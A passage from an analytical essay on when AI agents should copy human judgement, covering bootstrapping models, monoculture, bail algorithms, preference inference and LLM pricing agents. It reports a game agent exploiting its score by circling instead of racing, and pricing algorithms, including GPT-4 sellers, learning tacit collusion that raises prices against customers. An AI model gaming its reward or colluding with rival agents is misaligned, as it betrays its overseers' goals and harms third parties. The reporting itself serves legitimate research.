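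The models' advantage was larger when outcomes were predictable and people were inconsistent, and smaller when people had more expertise or had to find the relevant clues themselves. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviewed 35 studies in which people got no feedback. It also found that models did better overall, but it found no clear effect of expertise. In some of the studies, models did worse than people. For example, when clinicians and students estimated IQ from inkblot tests, the models' correlations were 0.14 to 0.19 lower than the people's.

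None of this shows that the experts had a good method. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared models of judges with formulas whose weights did not come from the judges. Some formulas used random weights, with only the direction of each variable's effect fixed in advance. Another weighted all the variables equally.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
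|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five tasks, and random weights did about as well as those models overall. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing which information to look at but bad at combining it. So when a copy beats the people it copies, it may do so mostly because it is consistent.

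Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. But when Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, 72% of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly classified 80% of the firms.

Goldberg's data also show how little copying people can achieve when they share a mistake. The best formula, a weighted sum fitted to the actual diagnoses, reached 0.46, so averaging all 29 psychologists closed only about two-fifths of the gap between the typical psychologist and that formula. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share misconceptions about the information, a model of the judges will reproduce them.

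Correlations also don't reveal the kind of bias the roofers had. If every psychologist rated every patient two points too high, the correlations would not change. These studies are good evidence that inconsistency does harm, but they can't show how much of a profession's squared error is bias.

A developer can try to remove a shared bias by training on outcomes instead of people's judgements. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, expects that algorithms can counteract or even eliminate cognitive biases, because they rely on statistical predictors rather than mental shortcuts. But he accepts that they can perpetuate discrimination if it has affected their inputs or the outcome they predict.

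### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

The effect seen in simple weighted sums also appears in neural networks that imitate people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of online chess games. The models learned only to predict the next character, and their training data didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and another from those up to 1500. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them.

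Such a model gives every possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it uses the probabilities to pick a move. At temperature 1, it picks each move as often as people do. Lower temperatures favour the most likely moves, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always plays the most popular move.

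Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move and the other 60% split evenly among 12 blunders, 5% each. At temperature 1, the model is right 40% of the time. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities, giving 0.16 for the right move and 0.0025 for each blunder, and after rescaling it is right 84% of the time. Near zero, it almost always plays the most common human move, which is the right one here because the errors are spread over so many blunders.

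Now suppose the 60% all choose the same wrong move. That move gets the most votes, and at a temperature near zero the model plays it every time. The model is then worse than the average player, who finds the right move in 40% of games. Lowering the temperature therefore removes noise but makes a popular mistake more frequent.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that in their idealised setting a model at temperature 1 can't outperform the best of the people it copies, because its results are an average of theirs. But at temperature 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 played at around 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions. The estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

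The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that this doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to measure, the stronger groups' moves varied less. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because stronger players might vary less simply because they agree on good moves. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking how often each group's most popular move is a mistake.

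### The same mistake in a thousand offices

Using copies of one model also changes how mistakes are distributed across decisions. Suppose that 1,000 benefit offices each receive an unfamiliar kind of application, and each has a 5% chance of deciding it wrongly. If their errors are independent, they will make 50 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. If all the offices use one model that gives the same answer everywhere, there is a 95% chance of no mistakes and a 5% chance of 1,000. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation is about 218.

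Real offices lie somewhere between these extremes, because their staff share training and prejudices. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two offices, N the number of offices and p the chance of error:

variance of the number of mistakes = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 7 to 69. A shared model could avoid this by sampling from the distribution of human decisions independently for each office. It would then make as many errors as people do, and applicants with identical claims would get different answers. A government that wants consistent decisions has to accept that errors will be correlated across offices.

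Economists and computer scientists call the use of one system by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less accurate judges would. In a simplified hiring example, two employers' recruiters each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, independently, so 1% of good applicants who apply to both are rejected twice. If both employers switch to a shared algorithm that wrongly rejects only 8%, each is right to prefer it, but 8% of good applicants who apply to both are now rejected twice.

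Researchers still dispute how much this matters overall. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss of total welfare in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. But some people can do much worse even when total welfare barely falls. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a study by Peng and Garg of markets in which applicants and employers choose each other. The study found that monoculture could help applicants find viable matches but made results more variable, disproportionately for high-risk individuals.

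AI systems from different suppliers may still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined this problem, and later papers measured the correlation in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, each built by a different company, on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, and GPT-4o is old, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

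Copies of one model aren't independent either. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. N agents with an average error correlation of ρ are worth N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] independent forecasters, so ten such agents are worth about 1.4. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the other nine agents added little.

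Models can agree often even when they are independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much agreement to expect depends on how hard the questions are. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions (0.8² + 0.2²). But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each gets 60% of the hard ones right. They then agree on 76%, without any shared flaw. People also fail together on hard cases. A fair test of monoculture therefore compares the agents' errors with those of the people they would replace, on the same cases.

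Agents that copy people could in principle keep some of the variety among those people, but language models seem to lose it, at least by default. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' output in text and code tasks was less varied than the human-written material they were trained on, and that the loss was hard to reverse.

### When a person checks the agent

A person who checks an agent's work needs its errors to differ from her own. Suppose an agent and a checker each decide the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong in about 10 cases and disagree in about 180. A second look at the disagreements could correct every error except the shared ones. If the agent has learned from people like her, they might both be wrong in 60 cases. They would then disagree in only 80, which saves her time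 but leaves 60 errors unnoticed. For instance, an agent trained on radiologists' reports might miss the same tumours as the radiologist who checks it.

Disagreements only help if the pair can settle them correctly, and one way to do so is to consider how sure each side is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, developed a statistical method for combining people's and machines' classifications that accounts for differences in how the two express confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* uses a similar framework and estimates from data how closely the person's judgements and the machine's are correlated; the closer the correlation, the less a second opinion adds.

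*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* uses the term complementarity only for human-AI pairs that outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Many experiments show only that people do better with AI than without it. That is a much weaker result when the AI is more accurate than the people, because they could have improved by accepting its every suggestion.

The need for different errors conflicts with the need for predictability. Someone who predicts an agent by asking herself what she would do will foresee only the mistakes she would also make, which are the ones she is least likely to catch. The conflict is smaller if the agent's errors are unlike hers but follow a pattern she can learn. The clerk who checked invoices was in this position before the update.

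How people work with the agent also matters. A driver meeting a self-driving car at a junction has a second or two to anticipate what it will do and can't correct it. An auditor has time to compare her answers with an agent's and gains little from one that thinks as she does. A surgeon working with a robot may need both to predict its movements and to check its judgement, so it could make sense for the robot to move like a human but judge differently.

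### Measuring error before copying it

A developer can measure much of the pattern of human error with a fairly small study. Ten practitioners could each judge 50 past cases independently, then judge them again some weeks later, with the repeats hidden among new cases. Comparing each person's two answers shows how much their judgement varies from day to day, and comparing answers across people shows how much they disagree. Where the true outcomes are known, comparing them with the average answer also gives an estimate of the bias. Outcomes are often only partly known, as in bail decisions, where nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

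The developer has to calculate bias separately for each kind of case, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If claims adjusters overestimate small claims by 6 and underestimate large ones by 6, their average error is zero, but a copy of them would still have a squared error of 36 on every claim. The developer also has to subtract the noise that remains in the average of ten people's answers. The squared error of that average includes a tenth of one person's squared noise, which is 3.6 for the plumbers. Without the subtraction, the developer would estimate their squared bias at 7.6, nearly double the true value of 4.

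The developer should also run the same 50 cases through the agent and competing systems to see whether the systems' errors are more correlated with one another than practitioners' errors are. If a person will check the agent's work, it matters more whether the agent shares that person's errors than whether it shares those of competing systems. Fifty cases may be too few when errors are rare, since a 5% error rate would yield only two or three mistakes per system.

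The developer needs to record rare, severe errors separately. Squared error counts one mistake of £1,000 the same as a hundred mistakes of £100, but a wrong benefit decision that causes a family to lose its home can do more harm than many small errors. The developer also needs to know whether the mistakes keep falling on the same people and whether those people can try elsewhere. In the hiring example, each employer's records would show the share of good applicants wrongly rejected falling from 10% to 8%. Only data that track applicants across employers would show that eight times as many had been rejected by both.

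## Is there a standard good enough to replace human practice?

An agent should depart from human practice only if the standard that justifies the departure is more reliable than the practice. Every plumbing job ends with a final bill, so we can say that plumbers quote £200 too little. Many decisions can't be checked this way. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether he would have come back to court, and siblings dividing an inheritance may not even agree on what a good division would be.

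### Five kinds of benchmark

Normative benchmarks fall into roughly five kinds, listed here from the most reliable to the least.

| Basis of the benchmark | Example | What an agent can safely do |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes observed for every choice | Chess | Optimise freely, provided the score is the real goal |
| Outcomes observed for some choices | Bail, lending | Change decisions where records show the outcome, or where even a worst-case estimate shows a gain |
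| Expert agreement | Reading X-rays | Follow the consensus, and refer cases on which experts split |
| Written rules | The traffic code | Obey them, and use another standard to choose among permitted actions |
| Contested values | Dividing an inheritance | Set out the options and leave the choice to the people entitled to make it |

Chess comes first because a program can play out every move from the same position, including those that people reject. But seeing every outcome doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. An agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a bug that earned it a high score for crashing round in circles without finishing the course (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*).

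Expert agreement is a weaker standard than outcomes because experts can share a mistake. Goldberg needed the patients' actual diagnoses to discover that his psychologists' average rating was less accurate than the best formula. Even close agreement among the psychologists would not have revealed this.

Written rules usually separate permitted actions from forbidden ones without ranking the permitted ones. A driving agent that minimised journey time within the speed limits would pass a crowded school gate at exactly the limit. People who write rules expect readers to use some common sense, as judges do when they apply a statute to a case its drafters didn't foresee.

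The order has exceptions. A clear rule can be a better guide than a divided panel of experts. One domain can also involve several kinds of benchmark. Bail decisions, for example, involve an outcome, a legal rule about which risks count, and a dispute about racial equality.

### What the bail study measured

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges' decisions in New York City with an algorithm's predictions. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so "crime" in the New York results means a missed court date unless otherwise specified.

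The study's data, detailed in its 2017 working paper, covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The algorithm estimated each defendant's risk from the current charge, criminal record and age. It used a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

For the riskiest 1% of defendants, the algorithm predicted a 62.6% chance of failing to appear in court. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released did fail to appear. The judges may have assessed the risk correctly but thought jail so harmful that only an even higher risk could justify it.

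The researchers also had no outcomes for the defendants in jail. Computer scientists call this the selective-labels problem, in which the people under study decide which cases will have a recorded outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate it with gang tattoos that judges can see but the data don't record. Suppose 40 of 100 young defendants have such a tattoo. Judges jail those 40 and release the other 60, of whom 6 miss their court date. An algorithm trained on these records will estimate that young defendants have a 10% risk of missing court, and may recommend releasing all 100. If half of the tattooed defendants would miss court, releasing everyone would lead to 26 missed court dates instead of the predicted 10.

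### How lenient judges supplied the missing outcomes

Differences between judges offered a partial solution. Within one courthouse, in a given month and on a given day of the week, the judge who hears a case depends on who is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer.

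The researchers started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, since the records show what all of them did after release. They then asked which of these people to jail to match the stricter judges' release rate. The table compares three ways of choosing whom to jail.

| Who or what selects the extra 6.6 points to jail | Reduction in missed court dates |
|---|---|
| The second most lenient group of judges | 9.9% |
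| A model of judges' own decisions | 13.4% |
| The algorithm that predicts defendants' risk | 20.1% |

The stricter judges could have chosen all the extra people they jailed from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. These judges were therefore ranking defendants differently from the algorithm, and jailing people in that order prevented fewer missed court dates.

The model in the middle row applies Goldberg's method to judges. It learned only to predict whom judges would release, from data that didn't include who later missed court. Copying the judges without their inconsistency achieved about a third of the risk algorithm's improvement, and the rest required data on outcomes.

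The comparison would be unfair if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting warning signs that the data miss. The people they released would then be safer than people released by stricter judges who look similar in the data. To check this, the researchers trained a model on the people the lenient judges released and used it to predict outcomes for those the stricter judges released. The predictions were about right on average, which suggests that the lenient judges were not unusually good at spotting such signs.

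This method works only for evaluating decisions to jail more people. An algorithm that replaced judges' rankings would also release some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, they estimate that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without causing more missed dates.

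They also tested a worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The gains fell to about 14% and 19%, but stayed above zero because much of the benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the outcomes for those people were on record. All these figures assume that judges would always follow the algorithm, which they probably wouldn't.

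### What a missed court date leaves out

Judges may care about outcomes other than court attendance, and the researchers could check some of these. At the judges' release rate, the algorithm trained on missed court dates also reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for violent crime by 15%. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1% of the jail population under the algorithm and 88.9% under the judges. When the researchers capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail at the judges' level, the algorithm kept almost all of its advantage.

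Copying the judges would not have been racially neutral either. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from the disparate impact of the release decisions, and the remaining third from differences in the two groups' average risk.

The data did not record defendants' employment or family circumstances. Jail can cost a defendant a job and strain a family, but a comparison that holds the jailing rate constant treats every jailing as equally harmful. A judge who spares a single parent out of compassion may therefore look like a poor forecaster. Kleinberg and colleagues respond by citing a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave half of 16 judges guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines, which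 suggests that they had not been making the best decisions by their own standards. This is weak evidence, since judges might follow official guidelines for other reasons.

The researchers chose bail because the law gives judges a narrow task there. They warn against applying the same reasoning to sentencing, where a judge also considers deterrence, retribution and remorse. An algorithm that predicts reoffending better than a judge would not necessarily pass better sentences.

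A more cautious test assumes that a judge has her own goals, knows some things that the data don't show, and predicts risk accurately (UChicago Crime Lab, 2024). If her decisions can't fit those assumptions, she must be making systematic prediction mistakes. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make such mistakes. Replacing judges with an algorithm only where the mistakes occur would improve on current practice. That seems a sensible way to use an incomplete benchmark, because it leaves human practice alone where there is no evidence of error.

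### Are departures from the textbook errors?

Many decisions have no observable right answer and are judged against a principle of rational choice instead. From the 1970s on, Kahneman and Tversky documented how people systematically depart from the laws of probability and from expected utility theory, under which people should weigh each possible result by its probability. They treated many of these departures as biases produced by mental shortcuts.

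Gerd Gigerenzer objected that a shortcut can be good or bad only in a particular environment. For example, a fielder can catch a ball by running so that the angle of her gaze stays constant, without calculating the ball's path. Gigerenzer calls this fit between a shortcut and its environment ecological rationality. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) take a related view, resource rationality, which judges people by how well they use limited time and mental effort.

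Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to one's first guess, shows how a bias can be sensible. Suppose someone's first guess is 20 units too low, and each second of thought halves the remaining error. She loses 1 point for each unit of error and 2 points for each second.

| Seconds of thought | Remaining error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
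| 4 | 1.25 | 9.25 |

She does best to stop after three seconds, even though her answer is still 2.5 units too low. A psychologist would record this error as a bias, but removing it would take more time than the added accuracy is worth.

An agent with the same goal might lose only 0.1 points for each such step. It would do best to take seven steps, which would leave an error of about 0.16. So a faster agent may have no reason to copy a bias, even when that bias is sensible for a person.

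Anchoring makes much less sense when the first number is irrelevant. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Those digits contain no information about the goods' value, so a buyer gains nothing by starting from them.

Resource rationality can also make too much behaviour look rational. Armstrong and Mindermann note that it could in theory redefine many biases as optimal in some set of environments. They add that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would assume that people's goals are roughly those of evolution. Someone who decides how burdensome thinking is after seeing the behaviour can justify almost any point at which a person stops thinking. A better test would measure that burden separately and check whether people think longer when mistakes have worse consequences.

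Textbook principles have the opposite weakness, because they often reveal a conflict without resolving it. In a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between two gambles:

- $500,000 for certain
- a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing

They then choose between two others:

- an 11% chance of $500,000
- a 10% chance of $2.5 million

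Many people choose the certain $500,000 in the first pair and the $2.5 million gamble in the second. Removing an 89% chance of $500,000 from both options in the first pair produces the second pair, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. But people who choose this way could satisfy the theory by changing either choice. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

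### When can choices stand for welfare?

Economists often use people's choices to judge what is good for them, rather than deciding it themselves. This works well as long as the choices are consistent. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which they were inconsistent. Workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

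In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose relying on the parts of a person's choices that stay consistent. They treat option x as better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a worker chooses an apple after lunch and a chocolate bar in the late afternoon, but never a rice cake when either is on offer. An agent that orders his snacks can rule out the rice cake, but his choices don't settle whether he is better off with the apple or the chocolate.

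*Behavioral Welfare Economics* says the advantage is that economists don't have to make unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. Bernheim and Rangel also claim that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. To rank more, they suggest discarding choices that people made when they couldn't pay attention or process information properly. But the choices alone don't show whether hunger distorted the afternoon choice or the worker who had just eaten failed to imagine being hungry, so someone has to decide.

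Infante and colleagues criticise a broader practice, which they call preference purification. Its advocates treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with perfect reasoning. This presupposes that each person contains a rational agent trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. The critics ask readers to imagine a man with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control who is otherwise an ordinary cafeteria customer. They see no reason to assume that he would be unaffected by where the cream cake sits on the counter, because better reasoning doesn't determine how much anyone should want cake.

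Some philosophers reply that preferences ought to be consistent, whether or not people have an inner agent whose preferences already are. That answers part of the criticism, but there is usually more than one way to make preferences consistent. In another experiment described by Infante and colleagues, students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. An agent that buys or sells mugs for these students could make their valuations consistent by using either figure, or one in between.

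The same problem arises when an agent corrects a user's preferences. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) considered a physician who must treat an unconscious patient with only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey as a guide. They proposed estimating how far loss aversion and distorted probabilities had affected the answers, removing those effects, and acting on the result. But if the patient's strong dislike of losses was a considered view, the physician would be correcting something that wasn't a mistake.

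Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. Energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, and customers facing complicated tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest. Nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same electricity, so price gives a ranking that doesn't depend on how the options are presented. An agent can safely replace human practice in choosing a tariff, but no such ranking exists for choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar.

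### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

Perhaps an agent could solve the problem by observing people for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observation alone is never enough. They describe a person as a reward function R, which states how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour π is the result:

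p(R) = π

An agent can observe π, but many pairs of p and R produce it. Someone who always chooses the chocolate bar may love chocolate and choose well, hate it and always choose the worst option, or have no preferences and act purely from habit. All three descriptions fit every choice she makes. More observations don't help, because the proof already assumes that the agent knows what she would do in every situation.

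Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and found that preferring simpler descriptions makes the problem worse. A program for someone's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to add that she values whatever she does. A realistic description needs much more detail, such as how strongly anchoring affects her and why it affects her more with chocolate than with wine. Reversing both her values and her planner produces the same behaviour and adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

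Their poker example is less artificial. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want money and have worked out that Bob probably has the weaker cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the stronger ones.

In practice, one could watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that evidence also depends on assumptions about what a sensible person would do. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They infer that people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is acting irrationally.

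One common assumption is that people make random errors, and that errors with worse consequences are rarer. This fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because the agent then concludes that they wanted the result. Another approach is to learn people's typical mistakes from tasks with a known goal, such as chess games they are paid to win, and assume that they make similar mistakes elsewhere. A developer could also ask people which of their choices they regret, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the answers change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

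The proof shows that behaviour can't confirm the assumptions behind these methods, not that the methods fail. Rambachan's test of judges also depends on assumptions about what they know and want. Two developers could therefore study the same users, make different assumptions and build agents with conflicting goals, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which developer was right.

An agent that only copies people avoids the problem, because it needs only the human policy π. The problem arises when a developer wants the agent to do better than people by their own standards. This is a good reason to keep human conduct as the default where there is no outside benchmark, such as a court date or an electricity bill.

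### Do people cooperate too little?

Claims that people behave suboptimally in games often leave the benchmark unstated. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The table applies three benchmarks to a single round of this game.

| What the players do | Payoffs | Points given up by not betraying | Joint payoff | Gap between players |
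|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 2 each | 6 | 0 |
| One cooperates, one betrays | 0 and 5 | 1, by the cooperator | 5 | 5 |
| Both betray | 1 and 1 | None | 2 | 0 |

Game theorists who assume self-interest look for an equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only their own action. Mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium in this game, so by this standard both players make a mistake when they both cooperate. If the standard is joint payoff, mutual cooperation is the best outcome and mutual betrayal is the worst. If the standard is fairness, meaning equal payoffs, those two outcomes are equally good and only one-sided betrayal is bad.

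In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, people cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with a partner they believed to be human. That rate is 54 percentage points too high if the benchmark is the single-round equilibrium, and 46 points too low if it is joint payoff, using the numbers above. The equilibrium benchmark also changes if the game has no known last round, since mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium too.

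Small changes to the payoffs can also alter the ranking. If a successful betrayer gets 7 points instead of 5, one-sided betrayal has a joint payoff of 7, which is more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. An agent that maximised joint payoff would then choose outcomes in which one player exploits the other. The players might accept this if they took turns, but probably not if the same person lost every time.

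### Testing a benchmark before relying on it

To test whether a benchmark is valid, a developer needs some cases with a fuller record than the benchmark uses. For bail, this could mean following several hundred defendants and recording lost jobs, harm to victims and the reasons for missed court dates. If defendants often miss court because they can't get time off work, missed dates are a poor guide to who is likely to flee. Practitioners can also point to cases the benchmark seems to rank wrongly and explain why.

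Coverage depends on which decisions the agent would change. Suppose it would change 1,000 decisions, and records show what its choice would lead to in 700 of them. In those cases it prevents 100 bad outcomes. If it could cause at most 60 extra bad outcomes in the other 300, it would still prevent at least 40 overall. If it could cause 150, the developer needs more evidence, perhaps from a small trial that randomly assigns some of the uncertain cases, where that is ethical.

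The developer also has to ask the people affected whether they accept the benchmark. These people could compare pairs of outcomes, such as one more person in jail against two more missed court dates, and repeat the comparison after they have all seen the same facts. If they disagree less the second time, their disagreement was partly about the facts. If they still disagree, any single score will favour some people's values, and the developer shouldn't treat the weight given to each outcome as a technical detail. The developer should also report each group's answers separately, because an average can hide one group's strong objections.

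Finally, a benchmark that works for comparing people may fail once an agent optimises it hard. To check for this, a developer can train increasingly optimised versions of the agent and have independent reviewers judge them on a measure that was not used in training. Suppose three versions score 60, 75 and 90 on the benchmark, but the reviewers give them 55, 65 and 50. The benchmark became misleading after the second version, so the developer has to improve it or limit how far the agent optimises it. In CoastRunners, a reviewer who watched one race would have noticed that the boat never reached the finish.

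## What changes when the agent's behaviour affects third parties?

An agent can benefit both its user and its partners and still leave other people worse off. A standard based only on outcomes for the people in a deal omits this harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation gives the two players the highest joint payoff. But if the players are rival shops and cooperating means keeping prices high, their customers are better off when the shops undercut each other.

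### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to make. Customers buy Q = 12 − P units at price P, so the price falls as the firms sell more. If one firm sells 4 units, the other earns q × (8 − q) by selling q units, which is highest when q is also 4. If each firm maximises its own profit, both therefore sell 4 units at a price of 4, and each earns 16. Customers gain the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, which is ½ × 8 × 8 = 32.

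The firms would earn more by colluding, which here means that each holds back and sells only 3 units.

| Units sold by each firm | Price | Firms' earnings | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 15 and 20 | 24.5 | 59.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 | 18 | 54 |

Collusion earns the firms 4 more between them and costs their customers 14. Customers lose 12 by paying 2 more on each of the 6 units they still buy, and another 2 by missing out on the benefit of two units they no longer buy. The firms collect the 12 but lose the 8 they would have earned by selling those two units at the old price.

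The middle row shows why this is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that cheats by selling 4 units earns 20 instead of 18, a gain of 2. If its rival responds by selling 4 as well, the cheating firm earns 16, 2 less than under collusion. A patient firm therefore loses by cheating if the retaliation lasts two or more rounds. The firms don't have to agree on anything, as long as each expects the other to retaliate, and economists call this tacit collusion.

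### Algorithms that learned to collude

Pricing programs can discover this strategy for themselves. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had programs compete in a simulated market using Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge after every recent history of prices. When it has charged a price and seen the profit, it updates that price's score:

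new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes tries one at random.

The programs had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate, yet their prices typically settled well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level, which is what a single owner of all the firms would charge. If one program cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a while, and then all gradually returned to the old level. This pattern suggests collusion, whereas high prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew, but was still substantial with three or four.

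The main objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. Their prices began to rise much earlier, but a shop would need more than 800 years to complete 300,000 rounds if it set one price a day, and about seven months if it set one every minute. Few shops would put up with random prices for that long.

Language models avoid this problem because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 sellers in a similar market for 300 rounds at a time. Each seller had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.93.

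The researchers tried two sets of instructions. In the first, they repeated that the seller should protect its profits. In the second, they pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices averaged 1.69 under the second set and were even higher under the first, where total profits came close to the monopoly level. A shopkeeper could easily write either set without thinking of collusion.

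Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause of the high prices. They reran early rounds after replacing a seller's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the seller's price rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, it fell by 0.038. Both changes also erased the seller's other notes, but since the prices moved in opposite directions, the content of the sentences must have mattered. Planning to avoid price wars therefore seems to be one reason these sellers keep prices high.

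The effect persisted with a better model. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions, prices averaged 1.79, about 22% above the competitive level.

### Different models, different harm

Competing shops may buy their pricing agents from different suppliers, which might make collusion harder. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this in markets of four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. The table shows the sellers' profits on a scale from 0 (competition) to 100 (monopoly), and the customers' gain from 0 (monopoly) to 100 (competition).

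| Models running the four sellers | Sellers' profits | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79 | 21 |
| Gemini only | 72 | −19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24 | 76 |
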